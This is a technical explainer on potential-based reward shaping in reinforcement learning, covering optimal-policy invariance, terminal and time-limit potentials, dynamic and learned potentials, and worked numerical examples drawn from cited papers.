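# Potential-based reward shaping with changing, action-dependent and bonus-derived potentials

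## Shaping rewards and why fixed potentials are safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In many tasks, reward is rare. A robot that earns a point only at the exit of a maze may wander for thousands of steps before it has anything to learn from. Reward shaping can help by adding a shaping reward, F, along the way, for instance for each step that brings the robot nearer to the exit. The agent trains on the task reward, R, plus F, but the designer still judges it on R alone.

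An agent trained on the task reward R plus a shaping reward F learns to maximise their sum, and may therefore perform poorly on R alone. Potential-based reward shaping removes this risk by restricting the form of F. The designer assigns each state a number, its potential Φ, and sets F to the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current state. If Φ is a fixed function of the state, the optimal policies are the same with and without shaping, a property known as optimal-policy invariance.

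### Returns, Q-values and two learning rules

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each state s' follows when the agent takes action a in state s, a reward R(s, a, s') for that transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In a small grid world, for example, the state is the agent's square, the actions are moves in the four compass directions, and each move gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal square.

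A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, each multiplied by γ for each step of delay: R_0 + γR_1 + γ²R_2 and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 counts for 90 if it comes one step later and 81 if it comes two steps later. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. Some tasks go on forever, while others are split into episodes that end when the agent enters a terminal state, such as the goal.

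The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. An agent that knows the Q-values of the optimal policy can act optimally by greedy choice, taking the action with the highest Q-value in the current state. Greedy choice depends only on how the actions rank within a state, so lowering every action's Q-value in that state by 3 doesn't change the choice. Most of the theory of shaping relies on this fact.

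The agent does not know the Q-values at the start, so it keeps a table of estimates and corrects them as it goes. After a transition from s to s' with reward r, the algorithm Q-learning makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a) ],

where the maximum runs over the actions a' available in s', and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Using the estimate for the next state to improve the estimate for this one is called bootstrapping. Sarsa, a close relative, puts the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next in place of the maximum. Q-learning is therefore "off-policy": it estimates the value of greedy behaviour even while the agent is exploring at random. Sarsa is "on-policy", because it estimates the value of the behaviour the agent is really following, exploration included.

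### The bicycle that rode in circles

The standard warning about careless shaping comes from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They used a version of Sarsa to train an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward whenever it headed for the goal and paid no penalty when it headed the other way. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected reward on the half of each circle that approached the goal and lost none on the other half.

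A much smaller example has the same fault. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe four positions in a row with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, the step into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds 3 to every move to the right. Moving right between positions then gives 2 and moving back gives −1, so each round trip adds 1 to the total reward. An agent that shuttles back and forth forever collects more than any agent that goes to the goal.

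### Paying for changes in potential

The remedy came a year after the bicycle paper. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gave the shaping reward the form

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

In Klassen's row of positions, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 from left to right, a step right still earns the extra 3, but a step left now loses 3. The total reward for the round trip is −2, the same as without shaping.

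To see what this form does to the return in general, add up the shaping rewards over an episode, discounting each by its lateness. For three steps the sum is

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)].

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s_1) and the second contributes −γΦ(s_1). The terms in Φ(s_2) cancel in the same way. This cancelling is called telescoping, and over N steps it leaves

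shaped return = task return + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0).

In the discounted sum of shaping rewards, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only a start term, −Φ(s_0), and an end term, γ^N Φ(s_N). This cancellation depends on the γ in F. If the designer uses the plain difference Φ(s') − Φ(s) in a discounted task, neighbouring terms no longer cancel and the sum depends on the whole route.

Whether the two surviving terms do harm depends on whether the agent can influence them. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) take the same sum from an arbitrary step t, which leaves γ^(N−t) Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_t). They conclude that shaping preserves the optimal policies if the expected value of this remainder does not depend on the action chosen at step t. The start term, −Φ(s_t), meets this condition because the agent is already in s_t when it chooses. An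 end term must also meet it, or its dependence on the action must cancel against something else.

In a discounted task that never ends, the end term takes care of itself. As long as Φ stays within finite bounds, γ^N Φ(s_N) shrinks towards zero as N grows; with γ = 0.99 the factor is about 0.00004 after a thousand steps. That leaves

shaped Q(s, a) = original Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Two actions worth 7 and 5 in a state with potential 3 become worth 4 and 2 after shaping, so the gap between them is still 2. The identity holds for every policy, not just the optimal one, so shaping also preserves the ordering of policies. A policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped task falls short of optimal by the same amount in the real one.

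The 1999 theorem also shows that, apart from rescaling the task reward by a positive factor, the potential form is the only one guaranteed to be safe without assumptions about the task's transitions and rewards. Any other form makes a suboptimal policy look best in at least one task, though it can still be harmless in others.

Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can earn a positive shaping reward on single steps around a loop, and even over a whole lap. The common summary of the theorem, that loops earn nothing, is therefore not quite right. For example, if a six-step loop starts at a state with potential −1 and γ = 0.99, one lap earns (0.99⁶ − 1) × (−1), or about 0.06. An agent that circles for ever collects a discounted total of exactly 1, which is −Φ(s_0), but every other policy that never ends collects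 the same total, so looping gives no advantage.

A bonus for progress alone has no such limit. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested one in MiniGrid, a set of small grid-navigation tasks. They trained the agent with PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm. Their control bonus rewarded any increase in potential and did not penalize decreases, much like the first bicycle reward. They calculate that moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares, which takes six actions per cycle including turns, yields a discounted total of about 2.0, roughly what the agent would get for reaching the goal. No agent learned the task in 20 training runs with this bonus.

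### Where the episode ends

In an episodic task, the end term does not shrink to zero, because the agent stops after a finite number of steps in some state s_N. The agent's choices also affect which state that is. Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that the end term can reverse the optimal policy even though F has the potential-based form.

The example has one state with potential 0 and two exits, each one step away. The first exit gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With γ = 0.9, the returns are as follows.

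| Exit | Task reward | Potential at exit | Return with shaping | Return with exit potential set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1,000 | 0 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 | 0 |
| Second | 100 | 10 | 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 109 | 100 |

Shaping makes the worthless exit look more than eight times as good as the one that pays. The worthless exit looks better whenever 1,000γ exceeds 100 + 10γ, which is true for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, so the problem doesn't require an unusual discount factor.

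Setting Φ(s_N) = 0 wherever an episode ends solves this problem, because the end term disappears and only the harmless start term is left. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain the intuition in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Each step adds the potential of the state the agent enters, and the next step subtracts it. No step follows the end of an episode, so any potential added on entering the final state would stay in the agent's return.

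Grześ lists three versions of this condition. The 1999 paper required the shaping reward for leaving a goal state to be zero, which has no effect in an episode that stops at the goal. Grześ's 2010 doctoral thesis required the shaping reward for the final step *into* the goal to be zero. This fails too, because the problem moves back one state. If each exit has a waiting room in front of it, with a potential of 1,000 for the worthless exit's room and 10 for the other, and the last step earns no shaping reward, then the route to the worthless exit keeps the 900 it earned on entering its waiting room. The other route earns 9 on entering, plus a task reward now worth 90, for a total of 99. Under the 2017 rule, the last step takes back the 900 and the 9, so the routes total 0 and 90, as they should.

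The one exception is an undiscounted task, where Grześ also shows that all the goals can share the same nonzero potential C, since every episode then gains C. With discounting, the gain is γ^N C, which depends on the number of steps N, so zero is the only value that is safe in both cases. Suppose γ = 0.9, a near exit gives a reward of 10 after one step, and a far exit gives 12 after two. The far exit is better, by 10.8 to 10. If both exits have a potential of 100, the totals become 91.8 for the far exit and 100 for the near one.

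The same leftover can change the Nash equilibria in tasks with several agents, which shaping is meant to preserve. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Grześ gives the example of a two-agent game that ends after two steps with a payoff of +10, −10 or +9. Attaching a large enough potential to the outcome worth −10 makes that outcome a new equilibrium.

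Setting terminal potentials to zero protects the optimal policy, but it can make early training rougher. One of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's maps has a line of lava that ends the episode with no reward. Their potentials rise from −1 at the start towards 0 at the goal, and the lava also has potential 0 because it is terminal. Halfway along the path, a step into the lava therefore gives a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. Over a whole episode the shaping adds up to the same amount whether the agent ends in the lava or at the goal, so the lava is never the optimal choice, but an agent early in training has not yet learned this. With a potential based on straight-line distance, Khabibullaev and Dandekar counted more than twice as many deaths in lava early in training.

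### Episodes cut off by a time limit

Many training runs also stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. Published advice conflicts on what the potential should be in the state where the episode stops. Grześ sets it to zero for any state at which a trajectory stops, even if the same state keeps its usual potential in other episodes, and Müller and Kudenko do the same. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set it to zero only at the goal and in lava, and keep the usual potential at the time limit.

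Both can be right, because a time limit can mean two different things. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) separates tasks in which the limit is part of the problem from tasks in which it is only a convenience for training. In one example of the first kind, an agent can stay put for a reward of 0 or jump, for a reward of 1, into a trap that gives a reward of -1 at every later step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, and an agent can learn it only if its input includes the time remaining. In such tasks no reward follows the time limit, so the potential there should be zero. Once the remaining time is part of the state, this potential is still a fixed function of the state.

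If the limit exists only to give the agent fresh starting points, the task itself goes on, and Pardo and colleagues argue that the learner should bootstrap from the value of the last state as if the episode had continued. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an agent trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million. In this case the potential should stay. The shaped value of the last state is its original value V minus its potential, so the end term and the bootstrapped value add up to

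γ^N Φ(s_N) + γ^N [V(s_N) − Φ(s_N)] = γ^N V(s_N),

and the potential drops out.

Mixing the two treatments is an error because it leaves an end term. A learner that keeps the potential but does not bootstrap is left with γ^N Φ(s_N), and one that bootstraps but sets the potential to zero is left with −γ^N Φ(s_N). The end term matters less in longer episodes. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's tasks, with 324 steps and γ = 0.99, it is at most about 4% of the largest potential. With a limit of 20 steps, it could be 82%.

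### A fixed potential as a head start

Shaping with a fixed potential changes neither the optimal policy nor the ranking of the others, but it can still affect learning. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for learners that keep a table of Q-values, this shaping has exactly the same effect as adding Φ(s) to each starting entry Q(s, a) and then learning from the task reward alone.

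The proof compares two Q-learners that go through the same experiences. One receives shaping rewards and starts from, for example, a table of zeros. The other receives no shaping rewards, but its entries for each state s start at Φ(s). Suppose both take a step with no task reward from a state with potential 2 to a state with potential 5, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. The first learner receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. Since its estimates are all zero, its error is also 2.5, and its entry rises from 0 to 1.25. The second learner receives no reward, but its initial values for the two states are 2 and 5, so its error is also 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, and its entry rises from 2 to 3.25. The two entries still differ by 2 after the update. Wiewiora shows by induction that the tables keep changing by equal amounts. If they have done so up to some point, the next error is the same for both learners,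 so the next change is too.

The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. The two learners therefore behave identically under any selection rule that depends only on the differences between Q-values in a state, which Wiewiora calls an advantage-based policy. Examples include greedy choice, ε-greedy choice, which picks at random a small fraction of the time and greedily otherwise, and the Boltzmann or soft-max rule, which picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. The learners would behave differently under a rule that depends on the absolute size of a Q-value, such as exploring only while all the values in a state are below some threshold. The result extends to Sarsa, and to versions of both algorithms that spread each correction back over earlier steps. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that it holds for neural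 networks, where changing one estimate also changes others.

This gives a second way to see why a fixed potential is safe. Q-learning converges to the right values from any starting table, provided it keeps trying every action and lowers its learning rate suitably, so a bad potential is just a bad first guess that experience corrects. It also explains why the potential must be zero at terminal states. A terminal state's value is zero by definition and no update changes it, so learning could not correct a nonzero potential there.

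Poor initial Q-values can still slow learning. Wiewiora notes that when Q-values start below their true level, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions just to find the goal once. Learning can be slow even with an ideal potential. Müller and Kudenko tried one on a 25 by 25 grid, setting Φ to each state's value under the optimal policy, so that the best actions earned a shaped reward of zero and all others earned less. Learning converged quickly when the Q-table started at zero, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when it started at 1 or −1. An agent that starts at 1 has to lower its estimate of every action before it can tell which is best, while one that starts at −1 tends to settle on whichever mediocre action it happens to try early.

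The equivalence also requires Φ to stay the same throughout training, since no starting table can reproduce a potential that changes while the agent learns.

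## Potentials that change while the agent learns

A designer often doesn't know a good potential before training starts. In an unfamiliar maze, for example, the distance from each square to the exit is unknown until the agent has explored. One solution is to revise the potential as the agent gathers experience. The result is a dynamic potential, Φ(s,t), the potential of state s at time t. The 1999 theorem does not cover dynamic potentials, because its proof assumes that Φ stays fixed.

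In *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Laud (2004) had an agent learn its potential from simple advice while it learned to cross a 100 by 100 grid from the lower left corner to the upper right. Moves sometimes went in a random direction. All potentials started at zero. Whenever the agent moved up or right, the method adjusted the potential of the square it entered to bring the shaping reward for that move closer to 35. Learning converged after about 800,000 actions on average. With advice about only one of the two directions, it took about 3.5 million.

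Laud nevertheless thought that the changes had to eventually stop. If the shaping reward keeps changing throughout training, it may not reinforce any one strategy consistently. In that case, Laud wrote, "the shaped MDP is not defined", and the agent may not find a good solution. For potential-based shaping, Laud held that if the potential converges, the learner converges to an optimal policy. A diverging potential would prevent this. The potential could diverge if every step around a loop received positive advice, because each lap would raise the potentials again. This left open what happens when a potential stays bounded but never converges.

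### Matching each potential to a visit

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, argue that the potential never has to converge. They attribute to Laud the view that the potential must converge before the agent can, which is somewhat stronger than Laud's own wording. As a counterexample, they cite Grześ and Kudenko's 2008 method of deriving potentials from a plan. That method did not guarantee that the potential would converge, but the agent still reached an optimal policy.

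Their shaping reward is

F(s, t, s', t') = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t' is the time at which it arrives in s'. Suppose the agent enters a state whose potential is 5, and a revision raises that potential to 9 before the agent leaves. The next shaping reward must still subtract 5, because 5 is what the previous one added. The program therefore has to remember the potential of the current state as it was on arrival.

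The proof uses telescoping again. Take any sequence of states in a task that never ends. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards splits into an arrival part and a departure part:

[γΦ(s_1,t_1) + γ²Φ(s_2,t_2) + …] − [Φ(s_0,t_0) + γΦ(s_1,t_1) + γ²Φ(s_2,t_2) + …].

Every term in the first bracket also occurs in the second, so only −Φ(s_0,t_0) remains. For any sequence, the shaped return therefore equals the task return minus the first state's potential when the sequence began.

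To get from returns to Q-values, average over all the sequences that can follow action a in state s, weighting each by its probability. They all begin in the same state at the same time, so each loses the same amount. The result is

shaped Q*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, t),

where Q* is the Q-value under an optimal policy and t is the current time. The last term does not depend on a, so the actions keep their ranking. Devlin and Kudenko use the same argument to show that dynamic shaping preserves the Nash equilibria of tasks with several agents.

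If the times do not match, the cancellation fails. A programmer might, for example, compute both potentials from the latest version, which gives F = γΦ(s',t') − Φ(s,t'). The shaping reward for entering s_1 then adds γΦ(s_1,t_1), but the one for leaving it subtracts γΦ(s_1,t_2). Each state visited after the first leaves a remainder of

γ^j [Φ(s_j, t_j) − Φ(s_j, t_{j+1})],

its potential on arrival minus its potential on departure. The agent gains by passing through states whose potential is falling, and its actions decide which states those are.

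A potential that changes while the agent is in a state can reverse its choice of route. Suppose two routes each take two steps, γ = 0.9, and the second step earns 10 through state X or 11 through state Y. The task returns are 9 and 9.9, so Y is better. If Y's potential stays constant but X's drops from 5 to 2 while the agent is there, and the shaping reward subtracts only 2 when the agent leaves, the route through X gains an extra 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Its total rises to 11.7, so the worse route looks better. Subtracting the original 5 removes the error. Replayed experience can cause a similar mismatch between the potential added on arrival and the one subtracted on departure.

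### What can be left at the end

The proof sums over infinitely many steps, so it also requires the end term, γ^N Φ(s_N,t_N), to shrink to zero as N grows. Because a dynamic potential can grow over time, Bahrpeyma restates the theorem for tasks that never end, adding the condition that the potentials stay within common bounds across all states and times. With γ = 0.9, a potential that grows by 12% per step would make the end term grow, because 0.9 × 1.12 is greater than 1. If the potential grows by a fixed amount per step, the end term still shrinks to zero, because γ^N × N does. The bound is therefore a little stricter than the proof requires.

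The 2012 proof does not cover episodes that end. Devlin (2013) added that case in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. As with fixed potentials, the end term requires a potential of zero in every final state. The simplest way to do this is to add one more transition after the last step, into an absorbing state with potential 0. The task reward for this transition is zero, and the shaping reward is minus the last potential.

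### Random potentials in a maze

To test the theorem, Devlin and Kudenko used potentials that could never settle. A Q-learning agent had to find its way through a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each step earned −1 and reaching the goal earned +100. An episode that reached 1,000 steps started again.

The experiment compared three types of agent. The first received no shaping. The second received a new random potential between 0 and 50 for each state it entered. The third received a random potential between 0 and its current distance from the goal, so states further away tended to have higher potentials, which encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. The learning rate was 0.05 throughout. The agents chose actions randomly 40% of the time at first, and this share fell steadily to zero over the first 500 episodes. Each agent type had 100 runs of 1,000 episodes.

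The agents learned the 41-step route in all three conditions, but those with shaping took longer. Devlin and Kudenko attribute the delay to their choice of potentials. Uniform random potentials contain no information about the maze, and the biased ones mostly encourage moves in the wrong direction, although the correct route does lead away from the goal in parts of the maze. Laud's grid shows that a changing potential can speed up learning when it contains useful information.

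The maze was undiscounted (γ = 1), so the end term did not shrink as episodes grew longer, but the maze's layout made it harmless. Under the biased rule, the goal's potential is always 0 because its distance from itself is 0. Under the uniform rule, if the goal gets a random potential like any other state, the agent finishes with an extra 25 on average whichever route it took, because there is only one goal. In an undiscounted maze with two exits and a different range of random potentials at each, the end term could lead the agent to prefer the wrong one.

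### Why no starting table gives the same result

Wiewiora showed that shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the initial Q-values. Devlin and Kudenko's second result is that this equivalence no longer holds once the potential changes.

The proof compares a learner that receives dynamic shaping with one that receives only the task reward but whose table starts with the initial potentials, Φ(s,t_0), added. The earlier example of two states with potentials 2 and 5 shows where the two learners differ. As before, γ = 0.9, α = 0.5, the step earns no task reward, and the shaped learner's table starts at zero, but now the second state's potential has been revised from 5 to 9 by the time the agent arrives.

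- The shaped learner receives 0.9 × 9 − 2 = 6.1, and its entry for the action rises from 0 to 3.05.
- The other learner knows nothing of the revision. Its error is 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, as before, and its entry rises from 2 to 3.25.

Before the step, the two tables differed by 2 for every action in the first state. They now differ by 0.2 for the action just taken and still by 2 for the rest. In general, the first update after a revision of the potential shifts one entry by αγ[Φ(s',t') − Φ(s',t_0)] relative to the others in its state. This shift can change behaviour. Suppose a second action in the same state has an entry of 1.5 in the shaped learner's table and 3.5 in the other learner's. The action just taken then has the higher entry in the shaped learner's table (3.05 against 1.5), while the second action has the higher entry in the other learner's (3.5 against 3.25).

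A different starting table would not help, because the designer would have to know every later change to the potential in advance. The unshaped learner could reset its table at each change, but it would then lose everything it had learned. Devlin and Kudenko regard the result as an advantage of dynamic shaping, since a designer can keep guiding the agent's exploration as new knowledge comes in.

They also expected any difference in the ranking of actions to be temporary when an agent learns alone. They argued that both learners end up with an optimal policy under the standard conditions for Q-learning. But the standard convergence proof requires more than enough exploration and a suitable learning rate. It also assumes a fixed task, in which the rewards for a given transition always follow the same distribution, and a dynamic potential can violate that assumption.

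### Old potentials in the Q-table

The theorem compares actions at a single time t, when shaping subtracts the same Φ(s,t) from every action's value. An ordinary Q-table has one entry for each state-action pair, with no time index. The agent updates entries at different times, so each reflects the potentials in force when the agent last tried that action in that state.

The smallest case has one state and two actions, with rewards of 1 and 2. Both actions end the episode, and the terminal potential is 0. Suppose the agent last updated the first action's entry when Φ(s) was 0 and the second's when Φ(s) was 5, and each time tried the action often enough for its entry to reach the correct value.

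| Action | Task reward | Φ(s) when last updated | Stored value | Correct shaped value now, with Φ(s) = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| Second | 2 | 5 | −3 | −3 |

The stored value of the worse action is 4 higher than that of the better action. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees the order of the values in the last column. The stored values are not the correct shaped values for any single time. This example and the calculations below apply Devlin and Kudenko's definitions to a case small enough to work out by hand, and do not come from the papers discussed here.

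Whether such errors fade depends on how the potential changes. Suppose each entry is the plain average of what the agent has received for that action. The first entry is then 1 minus the average of Φ(s) over the tries of the first action, and the second is 2 minus the average of Φ(s) over the tries of the second. The better action is certain to have the higher entry if these two averages of Φ(s) differ by less than 1.

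If each visit brings an independent random potential between 0 and 50, both averages approach 25 and the offsets cancel, but slowly. A single draw has a standard deviation of about 14.4, so after n tries of each action the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of 14.4 × √(2/n). It takes about 1,700 tries of each action to reduce this to 0.5, half the true gap. Such noise probably explains at least part of the slow learning in the maze.

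Independent draws with a fixed average therefore amount to ordinary shaping plus noise. In the maze, the uniform potentials average 25 in every state, which gives no guidance, and the biased ones average half the distance from the goal. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can cope with noise around a fixed potential, but it does not test a potential that drifts.

A slow drift in the potential can do more harm than large random jumps. Suppose that, with the same two actions, Φ(s) falls by 0.01 per visit, the learning rate is 0.05, and the agent chooses at random 10% of the time. If the agent has preferred the worse action for some time, it takes that action on 95% of visits and the better one on 5%. As Φ(s) falls, the correct shaped values of both actions rise, and the stored values lag behind them. The worse action's stored value lags by about 0.2. The agent updates the better action's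 value only about once every 20 visits, and the correct value rises by about 0.2 between updates. Each update closes only 5% of the gap, so the lag settles at nearly 4. The better action's stored value should be higher than the worse action's by 1, but it is lower by about 2.7.

The agent then sticks with the worse action for as long as the drift continues, which is 5,000 visits if Φ(s) falls from 50 to 0 at this rate. If the potential rises steadily instead, the neglected action's entry stays too high, so the agent keeps switching between the two actions. A potential that swings slowly up and down within fixed bounds satisfies every condition of the theorem, but it can mislead a learner again with each swing.

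One possible repair is to correct the table each time the agent enters a state. The agent could subtract the change in potential since its last visit from all of that state's entries, so that they share the same offset. In the earlier example, the learner would lower the second state's entries from 0 to −4 when the potential rose from 5 to 9. Its error would then be 6.1 − 0.9 × 4 = 2.5, the same as without shaping. In general, an agent with this correction behaves like one whose potentials stay at their initial values. The correction removes the errors but also the new guidance, because in a table the mismatched offsets are the only way a later revision can influence the agent's choices.

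### Does the potential have to converge?

Chen, Gong and colleagues (2024) take a position closer to Laud's in *A Variance Minimization Approach to Temporal-Difference Learning*. They cite the 2012 theorem but add that it requires the potential to converge, since otherwise the Q-values are not guaranteed to converge.

Chen and colleagues' method keeps a running average, ω, of the learner's errors and subtracts it from each new error, which has the same effect as subtracting a constant from every reward. A potential of ω/(γ − 1) in every state would give the agent a constant reward of ω per step, since γω/(γ − 1) − ω/(γ − 1) = ω. They therefore treat the changing average as a dynamic potential. They prove that the average converges and conclude that their method preserves the optimal policy.

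The argument also needs ω to converge because Chen and colleagues' formula uses the same value of ω for both potentials, whereas Devlin and Kudenko's form would use the newer value for the state the agent enters. The two agree only once ω has stopped changing. In Chen and colleagues' tests with Q-tables, in a maze and on a grid with a cliff, all the algorithms found the optimal policy. The potential in those tests settles, so the results do not show what happens with one that doesn't.

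Much of the dispute comes from the word "converge", which can refer to the Q-values or to the policy. Chen and colleagues are right that the Q-values have no general guarantee of converging, because the correct shaped value is Q*(s,a) − Φ(s,t), which changes whenever the potential does. But the Q-values can converge even if the potential doesn't. With independent random potentials and a suitably falling learning rate, the entries can settle at Q*(s,a) minus the average potential. In the maze, the learning rate stayed at 0.05, so each entry kept fluctuating about as much as an average of 39 draws would, but the agents still settled on a route.

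Devlin and Kudenko are right that the optimal policies of the shaped task stay the same whether or not the potential converges. But they do not prove that a learner will always find one of those policies if the potential keeps changing, and in the drifting example it may not. Laud's condition is still safe for agents with a Q-table. If the potential settles and the agent keeps trying every action with a suitable learning rate, the old offsets fade and all the actions in a state end up with the same offset.

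Researchers still rely on the broader reading. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites the 2012 theorem as grounds for improving a potential throughout training "without introducing a bias towards suboptimal policies". This is correct for the optimal policies of the shaped task, provided the pairing and the terminal potentials are right, but it does not guarantee that the agent's preferences will be unbiased at any given point in training. Bahrpeyma likewise says that the theorem concerns the shaped task and does not establish how a particular algorithm will learn it.

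Even with a fixed potential, shaping that preserves the optimal policy doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents that could see only a 5 by 5 area of a grid with a wall across it, using a potential based on the shortest path to the goal. The shaping left the optimal policy unchanged, but in some runs the agent got stuck in loops and never learned the task.

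The two-action example suggests a rough check for a dynamic potential. An entry lags by about the change in potential between two tries of its action, divided by the learning rate. In the example, the lag was 0.2/0.05 = 4 for the neglected action, while the true gap between the two actions was 1. A drifting potential is unlikely to mislead the agent if the lag, even for rarely tried actions, stays well below the gaps between actions.

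## Learned potentials, stored experience and neural networks

Practical methods learn a rough substitute for the value of each state under the optimal policy and use it as the potential, because an agent that knew the true values would not need shaping. The potential therefore changes during training as the substitute improves. The systems that use these methods usually have a neural network instead of a Q-table and train repeatedly on stored experience.

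### Values on a coarser map

In *Online Learning of Shaping Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ and Kudenko (2010) had the agent learn a second, coarser value function alongside its main one. The method groups states into blocks, estimates a value for each block, and uses that value as the potential of every state in the block. *A new Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2019) notes that the method works with any grouping of states.

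Coarse values spread quickly because there are few of them. A 100 by 100 grid has 10,000 squares but only 100 blocks of 10 by 10, so value from a reward in one corner reaches the opposite corner in 18 steps between blocks instead of 198 steps between squares. Suppose two neighbouring blocks have values of 10 and 12, and γ = 0.99. Crossing into the better block gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 12 − 10 = 1.88, while a step within the first block gives 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1.

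Burden and Kudenko (2020), in *Uniform State Abstraction For Reinforcement Learning*, report that this approach learns a potential almost entirely from the agent's own interaction with the task, but that it transfers poorly to deep learning, where the learned potential often hinders the agent. As an alternative, they describe solving the coarse task with dynamic programming, which computes the values from a model of the task, and using those values as potentials.

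### The agent's own estimate as the potential

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, do without the coarse map. Their potential is the agent's current estimate of the state's value, multiplied by a constant η:

Φ_n(s) = η V_n(s), where V_n(s) = max Q_n(s, a) over the actions a.

Putting this potential into the usual update gives

Q_{n+1}(s, a) = r(s, a) − η V_n(s) + γ(1 + η) E[V_n(s')],

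where E is the average over possible next states. To prove convergence, Adamczyk and colleagues take two Q-tables whose entries differ by at most some distance d. After one update of every entry, the tables differ by at most (|η| + γ|1 + η|)d. If that factor is below 1, repeated updates bring all tables to the same limit, which happens for any η between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The limit is

Q*(s, a) − [η/(1 + η)] V*(s).

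The subtracted term is the same for every action, so the optimal policies survive. For instance, with η = 0.1 and an optimal value of 11, the learned value settles at 10 and the potential at 1. (The theorem as printed gives V*/(1 + η) for the limiting potential, which would be 10. The last line of the proof has the correct expression, ηV*/(1 + η).)

The proof assumes values stored in a table, exact averages over next states, and an update that replaces every entry at once. It also requires a small η, below about 0.005 when γ = 0.99. Above that limit, updates of this kind can diverge. Suppose two states lead only to each other, with no rewards, so that both true values are 0. If the estimates start at 1 and −1 and η is 0.5, one update turns the first into −0.5 − 1.485 = −1.985 and the second into 1.985. The errors nearly double with each update.

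A learning rate below 1 can remove this problem. With a rate of 0.1, the first estimate moves only a tenth of the way from 1 to −1.985, to about 0.70, and the errors shrink. Adamczyk and colleagues prove a related result for learners that estimate state values rather than Q-values. The learner's error, including the shaping reward, is

r + γ(1 + η)V(s') − (1 + η)V(s) = (1 + η) [ r/(1 + η) + γV(s') − V(s) ].

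Shaping with the agent's own values is therefore the same as multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the task reward by 1 + η, as expected for a potential that contains no outside knowledge. The match is not exact for Q-values, because they add a term that depends on the gaps between actions.

The experiments used values of η far above the proven range. On a 7 by 7 grid with γ = 0.8, exact updates converged fastest with η at about three times the permitted maximum, and needed roughly 20% fewer rounds. Adamczyk and colleagues then tested 40 Atari games with DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network. They tried values of η from 0.5 to 10, with five runs of 10 million steps for each value and game. The median score across games rose from 45% to 60% of the human level, and η of about 2 worked best overall. With the best η for each game, scores improved by more than 10%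 in 21 games, more than doubled in five, and fell in six.

The per-game figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the best of six noisy averages will tend to beat a single baseline average even if shaping does nothing. All values of η also shared one learning rate, so the tests don't show how much of the gain would have come from retuning the unshaped agent.

### Preferences from a vision-language model

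A potential can also bring in knowledge that the agent lacks. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko get this knowledge from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. Their method, VLM-PBRS, starts with 10,000 steps of unguided exploration by a simulated robot arm. Every 4,000 steps after that, it draws 20 random pairs of images from the agent's experience and prompts the model to pick the image in each pair that is closer to a goal such as "Open a drawer." A separate network learns to give the preferred images higher scores. The potential is this score, squashed to between 0 and 1 and multiplied by 0.9 so that it stays below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The potential is revised throughout training, about 250 times over a million steps.

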